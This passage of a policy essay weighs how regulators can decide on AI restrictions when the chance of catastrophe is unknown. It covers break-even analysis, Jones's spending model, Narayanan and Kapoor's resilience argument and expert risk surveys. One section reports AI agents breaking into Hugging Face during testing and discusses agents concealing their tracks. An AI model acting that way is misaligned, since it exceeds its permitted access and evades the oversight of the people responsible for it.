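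- Permit: 100(1 − *p*) − 1000*p* = 100 − 1100*p*
- Test first: 90(1 − *p*) − 150*p* = 90 − 240*p*
- Ban: −10(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = −10 − 40*p*

Testing has a higher expected value than permission when 860*p* is more than 10, so when *p* is above about 1.2%. A ban has a higher expected value than testing when 200*p* is more than 100, so when *p* is above 50%. If testing were impossible, a ban would have a higher expected value than permission when *p* is above about 10.4%.

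The formulas are the same as for the Hurwicz rule, with *p* in place of *a*, but a value for *p* is a claim about the world, which evidence can support or undermine. A regulator who requires testing only has to defend the claim that the chance of catastrophe is between 1.2% and 50%.

By the same arithmetic, Friedman's observer could learn little from the regulator's choice. If the regulator requires testing, the observer can infer at most that range. If the regulator bans the system, the observer can't tell whether the regulator thinks catastrophe is more likely than not or is following maximin.

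Sunstein's dollar examples show when the method works. In his cybersecurity case, the agency needs no probability because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose instead that the rule cost $1 billion and its benefits would be either $150 million or $5 billion. To justify the rule, the agency would then have to believe that the higher figure had at least a 17.5% chance.

He thinks the method fails for a technology that brings benefits of $900 million and a wide range of very serious harms with unknown probabilities. An analyst could calculate that a ban would be justified if a $90 billion loss were more than 1% likely, or a $900 billion loss more than 0.1% likely, but a regulator with no idea of the real probabilities could not use these figures.

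The break-even probability also depends heavily on the value the analyst puts on the worst outcome. If a technology will either bring $2 trillion or cost $900 billion, a ban is worthwhile only if the bad outcome is more than 69% likely. The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at no less than $600 trillion. If the bad outcome costs $600 trillion, the break-even probability falls to about 0.3%.

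### Working backwards from spending

Posner also proposed what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, in which the analyst divides a government's spending on preventing a catastrophe by what the catastrophe would cost. The result is the probability at which that spending would be justified.

Suppose a government spent $6 billion a year on a programme that eliminated the risk of extinction from AI for that year. Dividing by $600 trillion gives an implied probability of one in 100,000. If the programme only halved the risk, the implied probability would be one in 50,000. Officials who think the probability is higher than this have a reason to spend more, if more spending would help.

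Inverse cost-benefit analysis helps expose inconsistency, for instance when a government spends far more on one danger than on another that its own experts consider worse. But it applies Friedman's reasoning to a budget, so it faces Sunstein's objection too. A legislature may have settled on $6 billion because of lobbying, or because nobody could suggest a good use for more.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

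In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much a society should spend on reducing AI's risks. He assumes that developers will build advanced AI anyway, so his calculation does not address whether to stop them.

He starts from the value American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person. He compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

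In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. The baseline assumptions are:

- Without any spending, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, which would happen, if at all, at the end of ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending equal to one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

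If *G* is the total spent over the decade, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk in percentage points is

0.5 + 0.5 × (½)^*G*.

Each further year's worth of GDP spent on safety removes half of the remaining removable risk, so additional spending helps less and less. Jones finds that the next dollar is worth as much spent on safety as on consumption when safety spending reaches 15.8% of GDP a year. At that level, *G* is 1.58 and the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

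| Assumption changed in Jones's model | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The best amount to spend can also be zero. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, even the first dollar would do more good as consumption. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above roughly 0.24%.

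Jones admits that the inputs are very uncertain, so he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly runs where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

These simulations do not remove Knightian uncertainty. Jones drew the initial risk from between 0% and 2%, treating every value as equally likely, the assumption Sunstein calls arbitrary. When Jones raised the upper limit to 10%, the average best level of spending rose from 8.1% to 20.7%. Each run also finds the best spending for someone who knows its inputs, and the average across runs may not be best for someone who doesn't. The least certain input may be how much safety money can buy, since nobody has spent even 1% of GDP on AI safety.

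The calculation is still useful as an extended break-even analysis. A critic who thinks large spending is unjustified would have to argue that the risk is well below 1% or that spending would barely reduce it.

Jones has used a related model to ask what risk of extinction would be worth taking for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. In a talk, Jones (2025) reported that people would accept a 33% risk if they valued each doubling of their consumption equally. If extra consumption mattered less to people who were already rich, the acceptable risk fell to 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, people would accept a risk of about 25% even then, because in the model it makes no difference whether a person dies of cancer or because of AI. These are also break-even probabilities, and they vary more than tenfold with assumptions about what people value.

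### Fat tails and tiny probabilities

Expected value is least reliable when rare, extreme outcomes account for most of the total. Extremes are much more common in a distribution with a fat tail than in a normal distribution, such as people's heights, where they are so rare that an analyst can almost ignore them. Phillips-Robins cites American share prices between 1871 and 2021. A normal distribution with the same average and spread would have produced a largest monthly rise of about 16%, but the actual figure was 50.3%. Deaths from pandemics also have a fat tail, with the worst few outbreaks killing more people than all the others combined.

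To illustrate the difficulty, suppose there is a one in 10 chance of losing $10 billion, a one in 100 chance of losing $100 billion, and so on, with each loss ten times larger and ten times less likely than the one before. Each adds $1 billion to the expected loss, so the total grows as long as the analyst keeps extending the list. If each loss were still ten times larger but only five times less likely, each would add twice as much as the one before, and the most speculative disaster on the list would always add the most to the total.

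The economist Martin Weitzman found this problem in climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's estimates imply a 5% chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the distribution is normal, there is little chance of more than about six degrees of warming, but if it has a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1%. Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions about uncertainty and people's aversion to risk, the expected loss becomes infinite, so society should give up almost all its income to avoid the danger.

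Phillips-Robins replies that no loss is infinite, because nothing worse than extinction can happen, and people accept some risk of death for the sake of other things. But the result of the analysis then depends on the limit the analyst puts on the loss. Posner's minimum of $600 trillion for extinction comes to about $75,000 for each person now alive, while Jones values an American life at $10 million. Using Jones's figure for everyone would put the loss at more than 100 times Posner's minimum.

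A related problem is fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. If extinction counts as a $600 trillion loss, removing a one in a million chance of it is worth $600 million, possibly more than a clean-air programme that is almost certain to save dozens of lives. Posner gives the example of particle accelerators, which some scientists suggested had a minute chance of creating a "strangelet", a form of matter that could collapse the Earth into a very dense sphere. If extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone might justify banning accelerators.

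Ignoring very small probabilities isn't a simple solution. Phillips-Robins imagines one policy that is certain to save one life and another with a 99.999% chance of saving a million. The second is clearly better. A third policy, with a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people, seems better still. After about 1.4 million such steps, the chance of success is down to one in a million, although every step looked like an improvement. Anyone who rejects the last policy has to say one of the steps was a mistake.

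He answers that an analyst should believe a claim less the more extraordinary it is. A claim that a regulation will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests an error in the analysis. In some models this scepticism grows so fast that the expected value falls as the promised benefit rises. He would also require an agency to give a convincing argument in words when its figures depend on a tiny probability of a vast loss. That is sensible, but it means regulators must rely on judgement in the cases where the numbers were supposed to replace it. Maximin is no better here, because a regulator who follows it would ban the accelerator if the strangelet counted as a possible outcome at all.

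### What American agencies have to do

American agencies follow the White House's Circular A-4 when they assess the costs and benefits of major regulations. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in November 2023. In January 2025 the White House ordered its budget office to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one (White House, 2025). Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, confirms that the 2023 version is no longer in force, so the 2003 version applies again.

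Under the 2003 Circular, an agency should formally analyse the uncertainty in any rule with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more, using probabilities where it can. If the science is too uncertain for probabilities, the agency may describe several plausible scenarios without saying how likely each is, and add any information that helps readers judge between them. When it can't quantify important benefits or costs, it should do a break-even analysis.

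An agency that follows these instructions may end up with a list of scenarios but no rule for choosing between policies. In Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), Farber called the guidance on such cases vague and doubted that it was up to date even in 2003.

The return to the 2003 version also lowers the estimated value of preventing distant catastrophes. Agencies discount future benefits, so a dollar in 50 years counts for less than a dollar today. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the 2023 version set a default rate of 2% a year. The 2003 version uses 3% and 7%. Avoiding a loss of $1 trillion in 50 years is worth about $370 billion today at 2%, but about $34 billion at 7%.

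The White House still requires cost-benefit analysis. In November 2026, *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) summarised a proposal to exempt tax and benefit rules from it. But agencies now bypass much of this analysis, according to *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026). In January 2026 the EPA declined to put a money value on the health benefits of limiting nitrogen oxide emissions from gas turbines, because its estimates were too uncertain, but it still reported the costs and savings to businesses in dollars. An agency that refuses to estimate uncertain benefits may therefore take fewer precautions, because its analysis has figures for the costs but not for those benefits.

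Fraas and colleagues also criticise a requirement that agencies repeal ten rules for every new one and save more money from the repeals than the new rule costs. An agency proposing an AI safety rule would have to meet this requirement however large a catastrophe the rule might prevent.

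## The case that unquantified risk does not justify restricting AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists whom Tokson set out to answer, share Sunstein's doubt that anyone has a sound basis for stating the probability of an AI catastrophe. But they see this as a reason for governments not to restrict AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, they object to governments limiting what people may do because of a probability that nobody can justify, though they don't mind academics making forecasts or companies using them.

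### Three ways to defend a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting past cases, by calculating from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Forecasters estimate probabilities from a set of similar cases, called a reference class, and choosing one always takes some judgement. Car insurers can count past accidents, and two insurers with different data might disagree by 20%, which is close enough for their purposes. A country leaving the eurozone is harder to classify, but a forecaster can still look at other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone judge whether developers will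 build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which are the main things forecasters don't know.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no such physical system to model for AI. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this much less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and the estimate does not address whether such AI could be controlled.

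That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ by orders of magnitude. In a forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor praise as the best of its kind, a fairly high estimate from AI experts was at least 100 times a fairly low estimate from people with strong forecasting records. The reasons participants gave were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether regulators should trust the forecasters with the best records. They argue that someone who is good at predicting elections may be no good at predicting AI, and that forecasters' scores are a poor guide to who exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who never gives a figure below 1% but is otherwise just as good. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to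 have a 95% chance of scoring better.

The number is that large only because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event less than 1% likely. Exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but a good score on other rare events would still be weak evidence of skill at predicting AI. Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities at least lets people track who has been right about AI's progress.

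Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the usual scoring rules reward a forecaster for reporting the mean of the probabilities they consider possible. Someone who thought the risk equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10% would report about 3.4%, although their middle estimate is 0.1%. This point doesn't help their case much, because a regulator calculating an expected value needs the mean.

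One of the newsletter's readers pointed out that even with a reliable probability of catastrophe, a regulator would not know how much a particular rule would reduce it. Analysts can measure what an intervention against an asteroid achieves, because the asteroid has a definite chance of hitting the Earth if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable partly in order to sell them.

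### Why a guess is not enough

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say officials have to be able to explain a restriction to the people it burdens. The example they give is a limit on open models, which anyone can download and modify. People and companies that would benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative danger.

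This premise matters because the policies at issue could be drastic. If a regulator went by expected value, even a 1% chance of catastrophe could justify stopping AI development, since billions of lives are at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very unwise to base such a consequential policy on a figure that no method supports. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of possible levels of risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

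### Resilience instead of restriction

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, develops this alternative. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades as people worked out how to use them. It presents a future in which people remain in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs as the most plausible one, though not certain.

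Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by AI that acts against its developers' intentions a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already set, and further measurements resolved the question. A 10% estimate of nuclear war within a decade is different, because observation can't reveal choices that people have yet to make. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to fund research and collect evidence about how people use AI and how it fails. But the comparison doesn't favour inaction, since the measurements could also have shown that the asteroid would hit.

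They also think that limiting who can obtain powerful AI, which they call "nonproliferation", would make catastrophe more likely. Such policies include licences, export controls and bans on open models. Many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh controls. If only a few companies supplied AI, a flaw in one model would expose everyone who relied on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Defenders would also lose tools for finding weaknesses in their own systems. Sunstein would want a regulator to count these substitute risks.

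Resilience means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, wherever the harm comes from. An AI model that writes a persuasive email can't know whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on spam filters, secure browsers and staff training. Against biological weapons, they would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI. They divide resilience policies into four groups:

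- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the ability to respond, for example by funding research, hiring experts into government and requiring developers of high-stakes systems to disclose information;
- direct protections such as early warning systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI and its oversight more widely, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

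They describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies that would help no matter what AI turns out to be. They admit that policies in the last group could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. That is hard to reconcile with their own principle that a policy should do no harm if its assumptions prove wrong. Although a government can reverse a competition policy, nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

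In a comment on the 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, Aryeh Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody knows enough to say that restrictions are necessary. The 2025 essay partly answers him by explaining how restriction could backfire, but the explanation relies on disputed forecasts about AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims, among others, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without first aligning its goals with theirs.

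### What changed in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about jobs but thought AI's dangers abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, again for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They argue that the more of these features an intervention has, the more justification it needs.

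They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they cite the history of encryption as a warning about it. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages, because criminals might use encryption to hide. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They expect restrictions on AI to gain a few months at most before open models catch up.

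They concede that resilience is hard to achieve because it needs funding from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, and they call the American government's record so far underwhelming. They warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective. A regulator may therefore have to compare restriction with the poor defences that exist, and restriction looks better against those than against resilience done well.

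Narayanan and Kapoor revised their views further after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers during AI development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also call for more investment in controlling agents, and for standards on how AI companies run themselves, as a way to "pace the frontier".

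They still think events support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' behaviour became public while they were far from able to cause serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, so society had time to react. This is reasonable evidence that some warnings come early, but it can't show that all of them will, because an agent that hid its tracks well would not appear among the known incidents. The break-in also weakens a 2025 argument that a badly behaved system would fail in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, since these agents did their damage while the company was still testing them.

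### Harms that nobody can foresee

Bronwyn Howell reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Howell argues that regulators have borrowed the wrong method, risk management, which assumes that people know what could go wrong. That assumption suited older software, whose designers worked from precise models. But generative AI can produce an endless variety of outputs, and people use it within societies whose workings nobody fully understands. Rules based on risk management can't prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen.

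Howell criticizes the approach that the European Union adopted in its AI Act. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) traces that approach to the precautionary principle. The Act sorts uses of AI by their expected risk and requires developers to test high-risk systems before selling them. Howell would instead write rules for particular uses and accept that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She would concentrate on compensating those harmed, probably through insurance.

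Howell is right that a regulator can't write a specific safeguard against a danger no one has imagined, but some general rules don't require that foresight. The Act also requires operators to monitor high-risk systems after release and to have a way to shut them down if they cause significant unexpected harm. And people have already imagined extinction, even if they can't say how it would happen.

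Insurance is poorly suited to harm whose probability can't be measured, the kind Knight thought uninsurable. An insurer can cap its payments, but that leaves the largest losses uninsured, and after human extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

Howell's report also states what supporters call the innovation principle, that lawmakers should weigh a rule's effect on innovation before they adopt it. She wants a system that deals with harm "without chilling the incentives for innovative development and competitive deployment" of generative AI. The principle is reasonable as a reminder to count forgone benefits, which cost-benefit analysis already requires. But it doesn't specify how much innovation to give up for a given gain in safety, so regulators can't use it alone to decide whether to adopt a rule.

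### Does the burden of proof decide the outcome?

In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they look for reasons that forecasts might be too high but not too low. They argue that people who use high estimates to justify limits on freedom have to defend those estimates. As AEI notes, drug regulation instead puts the burden on the developer, who has to show that a medicine is acceptably safe.

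Suppose the regulator in the invented case can only permit the AI system or ban it, and nobody can prove that it is dangerous or that it is safe. The decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof, because the system is permitted if the regulator bears it and banned if the developer does. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that no existing method could produce a credible probability. If so, a regulator who required one before restricting the system would permit it whether a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 or 1,000,000. In practice, that requirement is a decision rule that, like maximax, ignores the worst outcome.

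They answer that the burden concerns legitimacy, not how to weigh outcomes, because a government that coerces people owes them reasons, while a company may act on a guess. This explains why the government has to justify a ban, but not why a developer needs no justification for exposing other people to danger, when reasonable people can also reject the belief that its system is safe. Tokson adds that the principle, taken seriously, would invalidate much existing law.

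The sliding scale in the May 2026 essay is easier to defend, because a mild measure needs less justification than a ban. But all three features on the scale describe the intervention rather than how bad the harm might be, which Sunstein asks about first. A regulator using the scale would still have to decide how far the size of a possible catastrophe can make up for weak evidence that it will happen, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave this open.

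### Disclosure, testing and preparedness

Narayanan and Kapoor support many of the less burdensome measures that their argument permits. Disclosure requirements and incident reporting would help against fraud, accidents and discrimination even if AI could never cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor place voluntary evaluations before release low on their scale of extraordinary interventions, and say that these could give defenders time to prepare. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

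*Radical Optionality*, which also appears on the Institute for Law & AI's blog, argues that governments should now build the capacity to respond to transformative AI, because there is a real possibility that it will arrive within ten years and its effects are deeply uncertain. This recommendation overlaps with Narayanan and Kapoor's second group of policies.

The two views disagree when a precaution has a small downside but helps only if the danger is real. In the invented case, testing lowers the payoff by 10 if the AI is benign and raises it by 20 if the AI is flawed but fixable. Someone who ignored the catastrophic state would therefore require testing only if the chance of a fixable flaw was above one in three. Under Sunstein's conditions, the regulator could require testing without knowing that chance.

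Englander accepted that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but asked that they also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's no-regret policies would probably help if the risk is high, but perhaps not nearly enough. A government can learn from incident reports and whistleblowers that a developer is losing control of a system, but it still needs the power to make the developer stop.

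## Whether AI catastrophe has a usable probability and is credible

Limited maximin applies to AI only if the regulator can't assign a probability to the catastrophe and, as Gardiner added, the catastrophe is a realistic threat. These conditions are hard to meet together, because evidence that makes a danger credible usually also helps people estimate how likely it is. The rule therefore covers only dangers with enough evidence to be credible but too little to estimate a probability.

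### How rare is real uncertainty?

Sunstein largely concedes the objection that hardly any danger has a wholly unknown probability. A regulator might be able to put the chance of catastrophe from a pandemic or climate change between 2% and 30%, or from another hazard between 1% and 5%. A regulator who can't choose a figure within a range may still be able to judge how likely each figure is to be right. If 1% and 5% seem equally likely, the regulator can act on their average, 3%.

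Even a wide band of probabilities is usable for a given decision if the whole band falls on one side of the break-even point. In the invented case of the AI regulator, with only a benign and a catastrophic state, testing is better than permission above a break-even probability of about 1.2%, and a ban is better than testing only above 50%. A regulator who trusted a band of 2% to 30% would require testing and would not need maximin. A band of 0.1% to 30% would leave the choice between permission and testing open.

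### The newest expert estimates

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks, each rating only those in their own field. The researchers defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. The experts considered two futures, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are and one in which they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe by 2030 for four of the risks.

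| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The second column is useful to a regulator, who needs to know how much a policy would reduce the danger as well as how large the danger is. The experts thought that sensible precautions would roughly halve the danger. But Saeri and colleagues described those precautions in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined a different set of policies.

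The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has more recent figures, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026 from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. A catastrophe meant that, within five years, AI directly killed more than a tenth of the people alive at the start. The experts gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

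| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

One group of experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at about 21% for a single category of risk, and another put it at 1% or less for AI as a whole. Much of the gap comes from how they defined catastrophe. A large economy can absorb a loss of $100 billion, while 10% of humanity is about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

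Differences in definition do not fully explain the gap between the estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought this 62% likely by 2050 and, if it happened, 25% likely to happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16%. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability for an event with a death threshold 20,000 times as high, though that event could also qualify through financial damage alone. They may have been thinking of intangible harms, or they may have been more worried.

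News readers could easily miss these distinctions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised the Delphi results as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions, but an expert who answered 20% might have had only a financial loss in mind.

### Older surveys and the effect of wording

The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who put several versions of the question to 2,778 AI researchers. In one version, 1,321 of them gave the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of these answers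 ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

Forecasting tournaments produced lower figures but no more agreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, experts put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, and superforecasters put it at about a tenth of that. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later exercise with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical ones put it at 0.12%. Because the organisers picked people for their disagreement, the gap shows how far apart informed people can be but not how common such disagreement is.

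Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience gave a median of about 50% on a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, ten times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction, they answered more than two years after the researchers, and their question referred to "unimpeded" AI development, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

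Small changes in wording can also produce large differences in the answers the same population gives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey in which the median date for human-level AI differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question described machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person or the full automation of labour.

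In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. Existential risk worried 3% most and alignment and control 4%, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys demanding a probability hide respondents' uncertainty. But their own question measures priorities, and a regulator can't convert the answers into a probability, because someone can think extinction 5% likely and still worry most about unemployment.

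Individuals' estimates are even harder to compare. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects some of the higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. To use Williams's figure in deciding whether to regulate, a regulator would also need an estimate of the risk that would remain with regulation.

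### The forecasting record

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he forecast a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

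*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that experts in a 2025 survey were divided over whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

Forecasts of catastrophe may not be too low by a similar amount. A catastrophe requires capable AI, but people must also lose control of it or misuse it, and then fail to limit the damage. Underestimating AI's capabilities doesn't show that a forecaster has also underestimated the other two conditions. Unlike performance on a mathematics test, the risk of catastrophe also depends on how people react to danger. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to lead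 to protective laws before anything killed 10% of humanity.

Correcting for the error raises the estimates somewhat. Suppose a forecaster gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance, and accepted the panel's medians for 2050. The combined risk would be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. If the forecaster raised the chance of rapid progress to 60% because of Todd's results, the risk would be 3.4%. Correcting a very large mistake about progress would not quite double the estimated risk, provided the medians for each scenario are sound. Nobody can check those medians, because they concern an event that has never happened.

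A survey can also go out of date within weeks. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed national security practitioners in 2026. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, says many respondents had revised their predictions in the preceding few months. The recent loss-of-control incidents all came after the survey closed, and she is sure they would have influenced the results.

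### A band, no probability, or no list of outcomes?

Bounded uncertainty means that the true probability lies within a given range. The lowest and highest expert answers do not establish such a range, because the experts' estimates may all be too high or all too low. If the regulator uses them as bounds anyway, a range of 0% to 70% is close to Sunstein's example of near-pure uncertainty, 1% to 99%.

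Averages make the range of expert estimates look narrower than it is. Saeri and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5% for catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks. That interval describes how precisely they measured the panel's average opinion. It would shrink if they recruited more experts with the same information, although nobody would know any more about the danger. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise belief and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies".

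Kauk's main experiment is an extreme example of estimates that agree without being based on knowledge. He put the 2023 question to 241 AI language models, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, far narrower than the range of the researchers' answers. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys or experts, so Kauk thinks the answers probably repeat what people have written. An official who asked several chatbots for a second opinion would therefore find a consensus that does not exist among humans.

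The Forecasting Research Institute's medians for 2100 are a better candidate for a band. They run from 2% with slow progress to 10% with rapid progress. In the full, three-state version of the invented case, testing has the highest expected value at any probability in that band, so a regulator who trusted the panel would not need maximin. But because these figures are medians, half the experts answered below 2% for slow progress and half answered above 10% for rapid progress. If the regulator instead accepted the sceptics' 0.12%, the probability would be below the break-even point for testing.

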